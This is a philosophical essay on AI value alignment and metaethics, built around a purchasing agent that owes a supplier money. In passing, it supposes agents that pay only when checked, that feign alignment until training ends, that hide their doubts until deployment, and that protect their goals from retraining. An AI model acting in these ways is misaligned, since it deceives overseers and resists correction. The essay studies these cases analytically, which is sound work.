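Developers of language models train them toward the behavior they want, rather than writing goals in code or using Dewey's value learner. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to give more of the answers people prefer. Developers may also write principles in ordinary language and have a model judge answers by them. Companies publish documents about how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's model specification. In character training, developers train a model on conversations that display certain traits, such as honesty, hoping it will show them in situations the training didn't cover.

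These methods avoid the problem of defining harm for a computer, but they also need a value criterion. With human feedback, the criterion is the raters' approval. Suppose a developer trains the purchasing agent on simulated deals, and the raters can check its bank records in only one deal in twenty. In the other nineteen, an agent that falsely reports a payment gets the same approval as one that pays. This training gives some support to honest payment, but more to paying when someone is likely to check.

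A written principle can forbid false reports and include the reasons they are wrong. But a model that pays suppliers because a document requires it may want to pay them, to follow the document, or to please whoever wrote it. All three desires lead it to pay now, but they may lead it to act differently if the company rewrites the document, and a Humean will say they support different duties. Only the first gives the model a reason to pay that concerns the supplier.

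Character training aims most directly at desires of the right kind, but its success is also the hardest to check. We would need to see how the agent treats suppliers in deals unlike those it trained on, and whether it still treats them well after further training for another purpose. All training adjusts the same weights, so teaching version three to drive a harder bargain could also make it care less about late payments. Good behaviour during training might be weak evidence of such desires. If Bostrom is right that an agent has a reason to protect its goals, a paperclip version that knew what its trainers wanted would have a reason to act like version three until training ended.

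### Whose values to instil

Even with a perfect method for instilling desires, the company would have to decide which ones to instil. Suppose the director tells the agent to spend as little as possible this quarter. If it follows her words, it won't pay for the parts. If it follows her intention, it will look for lower prices and pay what it owes. If it follows the preferences her past choices suggest, it may pay late, because she often does. If it follows what she would prefer with more information, it may pay early, because she doesn't know how many suppliers she has lost. What is best for the director may also not be best for the supplier.

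Muehlhauser and Helm favour ideal preference theories, on which value depends on what people would want under better conditions. Such theories deal with the director's ignorance, but she might still want to cheat her suppliers if she knew everything. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating everyone's wishes, which would include the suppliers'. But people might still disagree after learning and reflecting as much as possible, and someone would then have to decide whose wishes count for more.

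We could also look for principles that people with different values could accept as fair. Rawls asked what rules we would choose for our society if we didn't know who we would be in it. Someone who didn't know whether she would be a supplier or a buyer would probably want purchasing agents to pay for what they had received. This gives us a good reason to build agents that pay, but it doesn't yet give the paperclip version a reason to pay.

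### Duties that a developer can delete

Even if all this works and the company gives version three a deep and stable concern for its suppliers, on the Humean view the system's obligation to pay them would still fail the retraining test. The company could remove that obligation by retraining the system a week before a payment was due, when the company stood to gain from doing so.

If obligations rest on desires, a human's obligations are harder for someone else to cancel than an AI agent's. A brain injury can destroy a person's concern for others, but an employer can't cause one whenever a bill is due. Promises are useful because the promiser can't cancel them at will. If the operator can cancel the agent's obligation by changing its desires, the supplier has little assurance of payment beyond the operator's willingness to let the agent pay. The supplier might then have a better claim against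 the operator, which knew about the debt and removed the agent's reason to pay it.

The company could make the obligation last longer by making the agent's concern for suppliers very hard to change. But developers may need to correct an agent whose idea of harm turns out to be badly wrong, and an agent that protected its concern from all retraining would also protect its errors.

A value learner partly avoids this conflict. If its criterion in fact favoured fair dealing, the value learner that was 80% confident in profit made a mistake by its own standards, unlike the paperclip version on Street's theory. When it changes its mind, it can conclude that it should have paid the supplier earlier. Its obligation can therefore survive a change in what it thinks it should value, but not the replacement of its criterion.

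The learner's future is less certain if its values change in some other way. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, notes that we can model an agent that updates its values as having probabilities over them, or as a series of different agents. If we model it as a series, we again have to ask whether the agent that holds the money is the one that promised to pay and, if not, whether it inherits the debt.

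### Whether it wrongs an agent to make it want its duties

So far we have assumed that developers may choose the agent's desires. But if the agent matters morally for its own sake, choosing its desires might wrong it. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the authorities give babies of the servant class electric shocks while showing them flowers, so that they will grow up to hate nature and stay at work. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that we would do something similar if we made AI systems with moral status into willing servants.

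Bales considers a case that seems as harmless as possible. The AI systems are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy serving us, never have to do anything wrong, and are free to leave. They want only to serve and have wanted this since they came into existence, so nobody overwrote earlier desires. He still thinks we would impair their autonomy, which is roughly their capacity to govern themselves.

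Part of the problem is that an AI servant's desires all follow someone else's. It vacuums because a human wants a clean room and drives because a human wants to be somewhere else. Bales compares it to Thomas Hill's example of a wife who wears what her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and never treats her own wishes as important. She seems to lack self-respect, and the AI servant is a more extreme case because it has no independent wishes to neglect.

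The other part is how they came to want it. In an example of Alfred Mele's, Ann is a hard-working graduate student, and Beth is more relaxed. The dean hypnotises Beth to make her just like Ann. Beth's new devotion to work doesn't seem to be her own in the way Ann's is, even though their minds are now alike in every way that matters here. Bales objects to influences that show no respect for someone's agency, such as designing a being's desires so that it will be a useful tool. He doesn't think every outside cause is a problem, since parents and friends shape all of us.

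One reply is that the servants have nothing to complain about, because they enjoy their lives and wouldn't otherwise exist. Bales answers that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. For example, it can be wrong for a man to change his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table because he thinks she should eat something healthier, even if she ends up no worse off. He also mentions Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. Bales concludes that we have strong reasons not to create willing servants, though other reasons might outweigh them.

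Bales's argument fits version one best. That version wants its operator to profit because profit is useful to the operator, and it wants nothing else for its own sake. If it had moral status, it would be very close to the servants Bales describes. Version three cares about everyone it deals with, so its desires don't simply follow its operator's. But Bales says in a note that he would also object to making an agent that wanted only to promote the good, because we would be using it as a tool of morality. The same objection would presumably apply to an agent whose only desire was to do its duty.

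That doesn't rule out giving an agent moral desires among others. Bales suspects that designers can choose a being's goals without impairing its autonomy if they aim for its flourishing and leave it substantial freedom to decide, on reflection, how to flourish. A developer could give the purchasing agent a concern for its suppliers, along with other interests and the ability to question any of these desires.

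But an agent that can question a desire can also give it up, as Podschwadek warned. As Bales interprets Mele, a desire isn't autonomous if the agent was created with it and can't shed it, whatever the desire is for. An unshakeable desire to keep promises would therefore give the supplier the most security but leave the agent with the least autonomy. People can't shed some desires, such as the desire for food, but they remain autonomous because they can shed many others. So perhaps an agent could have one fixed desire to keep its word and be free to change the rest. This would restrict the agent less than a life of service would, and the developer could justify it by pointing to the people the agent will deal with. The justification would be weaker if the developer's only aim was to sell more purchasing agents.

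Retraining raises a different problem, which Bales sets aside. If the paperclip version already has moral status, developers who retrain it to care about suppliers are treating it much as the dean treated Beth. They may have a better excuse than the dean, since Beth wasn't cheating anyone. They could also protect the supplier by taking control of the bank account, without changing what the agent cares about.

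If the developers wronged an agent by making it want to pay, the agent might have a complaint against them. It wouldn't obviously have one against the supplier, who delivered the parts in good faith and wasn't involved in the training.

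## Whether moral facts would do better

Developers can add or remove a purchasing agent's desire to pay its suppliers. If moral realists are right, doing so doesn't change whether an agent that has promised to pay ought to pay.

This obligation passes all three tests. It binds the paperclip version as much as version three. It holds even when nobody would notice a missed payment, because whether missing it is wrong doesn't depend on being caught. It also holds after retraining, as long as the agent holding the money is still the one that made the promise.

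Realism alone doesn't guarantee this result, because realists can disagree about which moral facts there are. If the right act is always the one that produces the most welfare, the agent may have to give the money to someone poorer than the supplier. Its obligation still wouldn't depend on its desires, but the supplier wouldn't benefit. We will assume that morality requires keeping promises.

A realist also has to explain how the moral fact gives the agent a reason to act. Foot's club member could admit that a rule applied to him and deny that he had any reason to follow it. Many realists answer that if keeping the money is wrong, the agent has a reason not to keep it, whatever it wants. This would be an external reason, so Williams would object that the agent may have no motive from which it could reach that reason by deliberating. Even if Williams is wrong, the supplier will want to know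 whether the agent would realize that it ought to pay and whether that would change what it did.

### Intelligence and final goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures the two as the axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. If the thesis is true, we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent agent to both discover what is right and do it.

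By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not rationality in the richer sense in which Parfit called indifference to pain on future Tuesdays irrational. Someone with that indifference could still be an excellent planner. The thesis is also only about which agents are possible, so it doesn't imply that developers would find every goal equally easy to install.

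If Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate, an agent could learn everything about right and wrong and have no desire to act on it. But Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

- An agent's existing desires might be strong enough to override anything its beliefs moved it to do.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the particular beliefs that motivate.
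- Someone might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire.

He adds that there could even be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them. But an agent might plan perfectly and still lack an ability needed to understand them.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower claim and tries to stay out of the dispute about realism. He thinks the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent can't use a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He sets such cases aside and argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal.

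One of Armstrong's arguments uses AIXI, an idealised agent that is about as good as possible at getting whatever reward we specify. No computer could run it, but we can imagine asking something like it to design an agent that could exist in our world and would make as many paperclips as possible. If the designer could succeed, a highly intelligent paperclip maker is possible. Anyone who denies this has to say that even such a designer would fail, and that a human society with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years would fail too. Armstrong adds that they must also deny that a society could itself pursue the goal of making paperclips effectively, which seems to contradict everything we know about people.

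A society could become very good at making paperclips if someone threatened to destroy it otherwise, but paperclips would only be its means of avoiding destruction. This case shows that intelligence can serve almost any goal, but it leaves open whether a highly intelligent agent would keep an odd final goal after thinking about it.

### Whether a wiser agent would change its goal

The philosophers Müller and Cannon think that a superintelligent agent would give up a goal like making as many paperclips as possible. As Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains, they criticise an argument that goes like this:

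1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses a risk to humanity's existence.

Müller and Cannon say that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. Humans might be unable to control a system with greater general intelligence, which covers every kind of thinking that matters to us. But only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, is compatible with any goals. A system that surpassed us in every domain would also surpass us in ethics. It would presumably realise that it shouldn't kill everyone to make paperclips, and a purchasing agent with this general intelligence would realise that it should pay.

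Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis is about how intelligence relates to final goals, not to moral reasoning. A superintelligence might correctly answer every question about what it ought to do, and write better ethics papers than any human, without caring about the answers.

Häggström accepts that such a system might sometimes reflect on its final goals, but he asks what standard it would use to judge them. If the paperclip version wonders whether to care about its suppliers instead, it still judges goals by how many paperclips would result, so it will usually have the reason Bostrom described for keeping its current goal.

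There are exceptions, such as a case Häggström imagines in which a much more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser obeys, its captor will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser changes its goal only for the sake of paperclips, not because it has discovered that ecosystems matter more.

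The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever system couldn't rise above its narrow view and recognise a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would always have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal of this kind, which is part of what he is defending.

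That assumption fits some systems better than others. A program that always picks the act it estimates will produce the most paperclips has a clear final goal. A language-model agent with one line about paperclips in its instructions may have no single goal by which it judges all the others. Häggström suggests that people change their aims partly because they can't see clearly what they ultimately want, if there is any such thing. If the purchasing agent is like people in this respect, moral arguments might change what it wants, whether they are good or bad.

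Peter Railton has a different reason to expect intelligent systems to be moral. Dung reports that Railton thinks learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to other features of a situation may depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, systems might usually become morally sensitive as they became more capable. In a summary of his article, Dung also mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts, so their leaving isn't good evidence of moral insight. Armstrong's examples range from Darwin, whom he calls very humanitarian, to the bomber Ted Kaczynski.

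Dung answers Railton much as he answers Müller and Cannon, by saying that a system can recognise what matters morally without caring about it.

Since humans seem to revise their final goals, Dung also has to explain why machines would be different. He suggests that our final goals may be biological drives, such as hunger and the need for air, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because people who lose their faith or take up a cause seem to change what they want for its own sake.

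He also suggests that training sets the final goals of many AI systems independently of their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to be excellent at earning almost any reward. A game-playing program may find a way to collect points by moving in circles forever, and getting very good at this doesn't lead it to play the game properly. Dung admits that we don't yet know whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills from just any reward. If some skills develop only in systems with certain goals, a system's intelligence would limit which goals it could have.

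### Judgements that move whoever makes them

Suppose the paperclip version works out that it morally ought to pay. According to the strong form of moral internalism that Dung considers, it must then be motivated to pay, because anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. Externalists deny that such a judgment guarantees motivation.

Häggström combines internalism with realism in what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It requires that moral facts exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that such an agent will act on them once it knows them. He accepts that if all three conditions hold, we should expect a superintelligent paperclip maximiser to give up its goal.

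In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other desires can defeat the motivation. An AI system needn't be psychologically normal, and a slight wish to pay wouldn't make much difference to one that cared enormously about paperclips.

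Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence moral. Internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and be completely unmoved by her own conclusions. They deny only that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what she says. Perhaps she uses "ought" just to report what other people call right, or doesn't fully grasp the concept. Similarly, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. Internalism is compatible with this, because it implies only that the superintelligence hadn't made a sincere moral judgement.

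A system that couldn't make sincere moral judgements could still plan, deceive and build factories better than we can. This is so even if such judgement is a kind of thinking, and the system therefore falls short of superintelligence in the sense of surpassing us in every domain. Ferrero's defence of constitutivism had a similar limit, since it left out systems that act much as agents do without being agents.

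The table shows what follows from each combination of views, assuming that the agent can learn any moral facts there are.

| | There are moral facts | There are no moral facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere moral judgements always motivate | Moral if it makes sincere moral judgements and no other desire defeats them | Motivated by its own moral judgements, which might favour paperclips |
| They motivate only agents of a certain kind | Moral if, in addition, it is an agent of that kind | Motivated by its own moral judgements if it is an agent of that kind |
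| They needn't motivate anyone | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Realism and strong internalism are the most promising pair of views, but they make a superintelligence moral only if intelligence also brings sincere moral judgement and a strong enough motive to act on it. This seems hard to establish without building it into the definition of intelligence.

Häggström mentions another possibility, which Armstrong pointed out to him. An agent that revised its goals might end up at one of several stopping points, depending on where it began. Developers would then have less choice of goals than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but more than if every agent arrived at one true morality. They would need to start the agent close enough to a good stopping point.

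Even a superintelligence that always did what was right might not be good for us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of a case where morality requires maximizing pleasure. The system would then have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram per second, and human brains would be far from optimal for that. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and the system uses the rest of the accessible universe to produce pleasure.

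### Reasons and shmeasons

Even if there are moral facts and the paperclip version can state them all correctly, it may still ask why it should live by the standard they belong to. Shamik Dasgupta develops this worry by contrasting reasons with "shmeasons", which count by a rival standard. In this case, we can call a fact a shmeason for an act if it helps explain why the act would produce more paperclips. The paperclip version then has a reason to pay and a shmeason to keep the money. Neither depends on what anyone wants, because we defined shmeasons in terms of paperclips and not anyone's desire for them. Dasgupta argues that nothing independent of us makes one of these standards the right one to live by.

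This question, like Enoch's question about why one should be an agent, is hard to answer without assuming the standard in dispute. If we tell the agent that it has a reason to follow reasons, it can reply that it has a shmeason to follow shmeasons.

A realist might say that reasons belong to the basic structure of reality, whereas we invented shmeasons. But the agent could ask why it should care about that difference. Electric charge may be more basic than friendship, but it doesn't follow that anyone should care more about charge.

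Timothy Williamson gives a more modest reply to a similar argument by Street. If two communities use "good" for different properties, they may not be disagreeing, but both may still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. This seems right, since a table's length would be no less objective if another community used "long" to mean heavy. A realist can therefore still say that the agent ought to pay, but the reply doesn't show why that matters more than what the agent has shmeason to do.

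In *Précis of Pragmatist Quietism*, Sepielli argues that objective ethical truths neither need nor allow support from anything that lacks ethical significance of its own. He therefore rules out appeals to the metaphysics of moral properties, the meaning of moral words or the commitments of agency. If someone asks why the agent should pay, a quietist can mention the promise, the parts the agent has taken and the staff the supplier can't pay. To the quietist, any further fact that made the standard of reasons special would be irrelevant.

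Enoch and McPherson object that a defender of shmeasons can refuse outside support just as firmly as a quietist can. The quietist can accept this and reply that it gives us no ethical reason to doubt that promises matter. That seems a sensible reason for us to stay confident, but it gives us no argument that the paperclip version would have to accept. On Street's view and Foot's 1972 view, we could also condemn the agent without its agreement. The realist can add that the agent is mistaken about what it has reason to do, and not only by our standards.

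### Where our moral beliefs come from

Developers who want to teach an agent moral facts need to know some themselves, and evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on whether they do. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it. According to these arguments, our values are in much the same position, because natural selection favoured whatever values helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they matched any moral fact. People who resented cheats, for example, may have done better in groups that depended on cooperation. If so, we might believe that buyers ought to pay their suppliers even if this were not a moral fact.

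Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain why this matters for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. If all our values are hopelessly mistaken, we can't make a reasonable guess about which ones to give an AI. We might tell it to follow whatever moral theory is true, but our belief that it should do so would also be in doubt.

Other debunking arguments apply only to particular values, such as the wish for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Even these could leave us unsure how to compare humans with AI systems. If the supplier were an AI system, for example, we might feel that its losses mattered less than a human's but not know whether that feeling was just a bias.

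Realists can reply that the argument would also discredit our eyesight and our ability to reason, since evolution shaped those too. But seeing cliffs accurately helped our ancestors survive because the cliffs were really there, and it is harder to see how knowing moral facts would have helped. Realists can also say that we should be more suspicious of an argument if it would undermine a very large part of what we believe. Dale and Saad think this may be a good reply to the most sweeping arguments, though it doesn't help much against the limited ones.

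Enoch suggests an explanation for how our values could agree with the moral facts even if those facts never influenced them. If survival is at least somewhat good, and evolution made us value what helps us survive, our values will tend to be roughly right. Critics object that this assumes survival is good, which is the kind of belief in question. A realist can answer that we also have to use our senses to check whether they are reliable.

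The challenge is greatest for non-naturalists, who think moral facts can't be reduced to natural ones and don't cause anything. Werner says in *Getting a Moral Thing into a Thought* that there is still no consensus on how, or whether, they can meet it. Realists who identify moral facts with natural ones may find it easier to meet. If the wrongness of cheating consisted in the damage it does to cooperation, for instance, natural selection could have made us sensitive to it.

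Street uses debunking to argue for constructivism. If moral truths depend on our attitudes, evolution shaped those truths along with our beliefs about them. Dale and Saad doubt that this protects our values from debunking. Evolution may also have influenced our belief that moral truths depend on attitudes. Some constructivists also think that moral truths are whatever our attitudes would support after full reflection. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to waste food might give up that belief on learning how it evolved. On this theory, the belief would then be false. So constructivists face some debunking arguments too.

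### An agent that debunks its own values

An AI system could apply a debunking argument to itself. Version three might learn that its developers trained it to care about suppliers with repeat business in mind, not moral truth. It might then decide that its concern has no basis. Dale and Saad compare such a system to a child with a strict religious upbringing who has doubts but doesn't explore them until she is free to. The system might likewise hide its doubts until its developers deploy it.

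They think developers probably couldn't keep these arguments from a capable system, because it could find the premises online or work them out. Training the system to accept every debunking argument would be dangerous, but experts disagree about which ones are good, so it would be difficult to train it to accept only those. The system might also extend a good argument too far. For example, after learning to distrust beliefs that come from tribal loyalty, it might give up the belief that friends and family matter.

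The paperclip version doesn't have this problem. It wants paperclips without believing that they are morally good, so it would have no reason to change its goal if it learned that no moral fact supports it. An agent that acts on its moral beliefs can be argued out of them. So if moral arguments could lead the purchasing agent to pay, other moral arguments might lead it to stop.

Dale and Saad would rather have AI systems change their values too little than too much, and they want humans to be able to correct the systems. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks. One system might judge acts only by their results, another might treat some acts as wrong whatever their results, and a third might defend common-sense morality. The parliament could act only if most or all of its members agreed, and an argument that misled one member might not mislead the rest.

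This could prevent a harmful act but might not help the supplier, because the agent can keep the money by doing nothing. If every payment needed unanimous approval, one member that had lost its faith in promises could block them all. Dale and Saad accept that their proposal is less attractive when inaction is also risky. The company could instead make payments automatic and require agreement to stop one.

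### Being wrong and being moved

Realism gives the supplier's demand more authority than Street's theory could. If the paperclip version keeps the money, it is mistaken about what it has reason to do, however well its values fit together. If its developers then retrain it to keep its promises, they have corrected a mistake, so a realist can explain moral improvement. If a company removes version three's concern for suppliers a week before a payment is due, version three still has to pay.

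Carlsmith doubted that objective values would give anyone the authority to issue commands. A realist can reply that there are also moral facts about who owes what to whom. The agent ought to pay because it owes the money to this supplier, which is why this supplier can demand payment or cancel the debt. But we need an argument for such facts, since the fact that an act would be good doesn't imply that anyone can demand it.

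The supplier still has to decide whether to deliver. Knowing that the agent ought to pay hardly helps the supplier predict whether it will, if the supplier has no idea what the agent wants. So a developer who believes in moral facts has much the same work to do as one who doesn't. Both need to train the agent to care about its debts and check how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. They may also want to put the money where the agent can't keep it.

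A developer who believes in moral facts might instead try to make the agent want to do whatever is right. If there are moral facts, this desire could lead the agent to correct its developers' moral mistakes as well as its own. But the agent would do what is right only because it had this desire, and its developers could still train it away.
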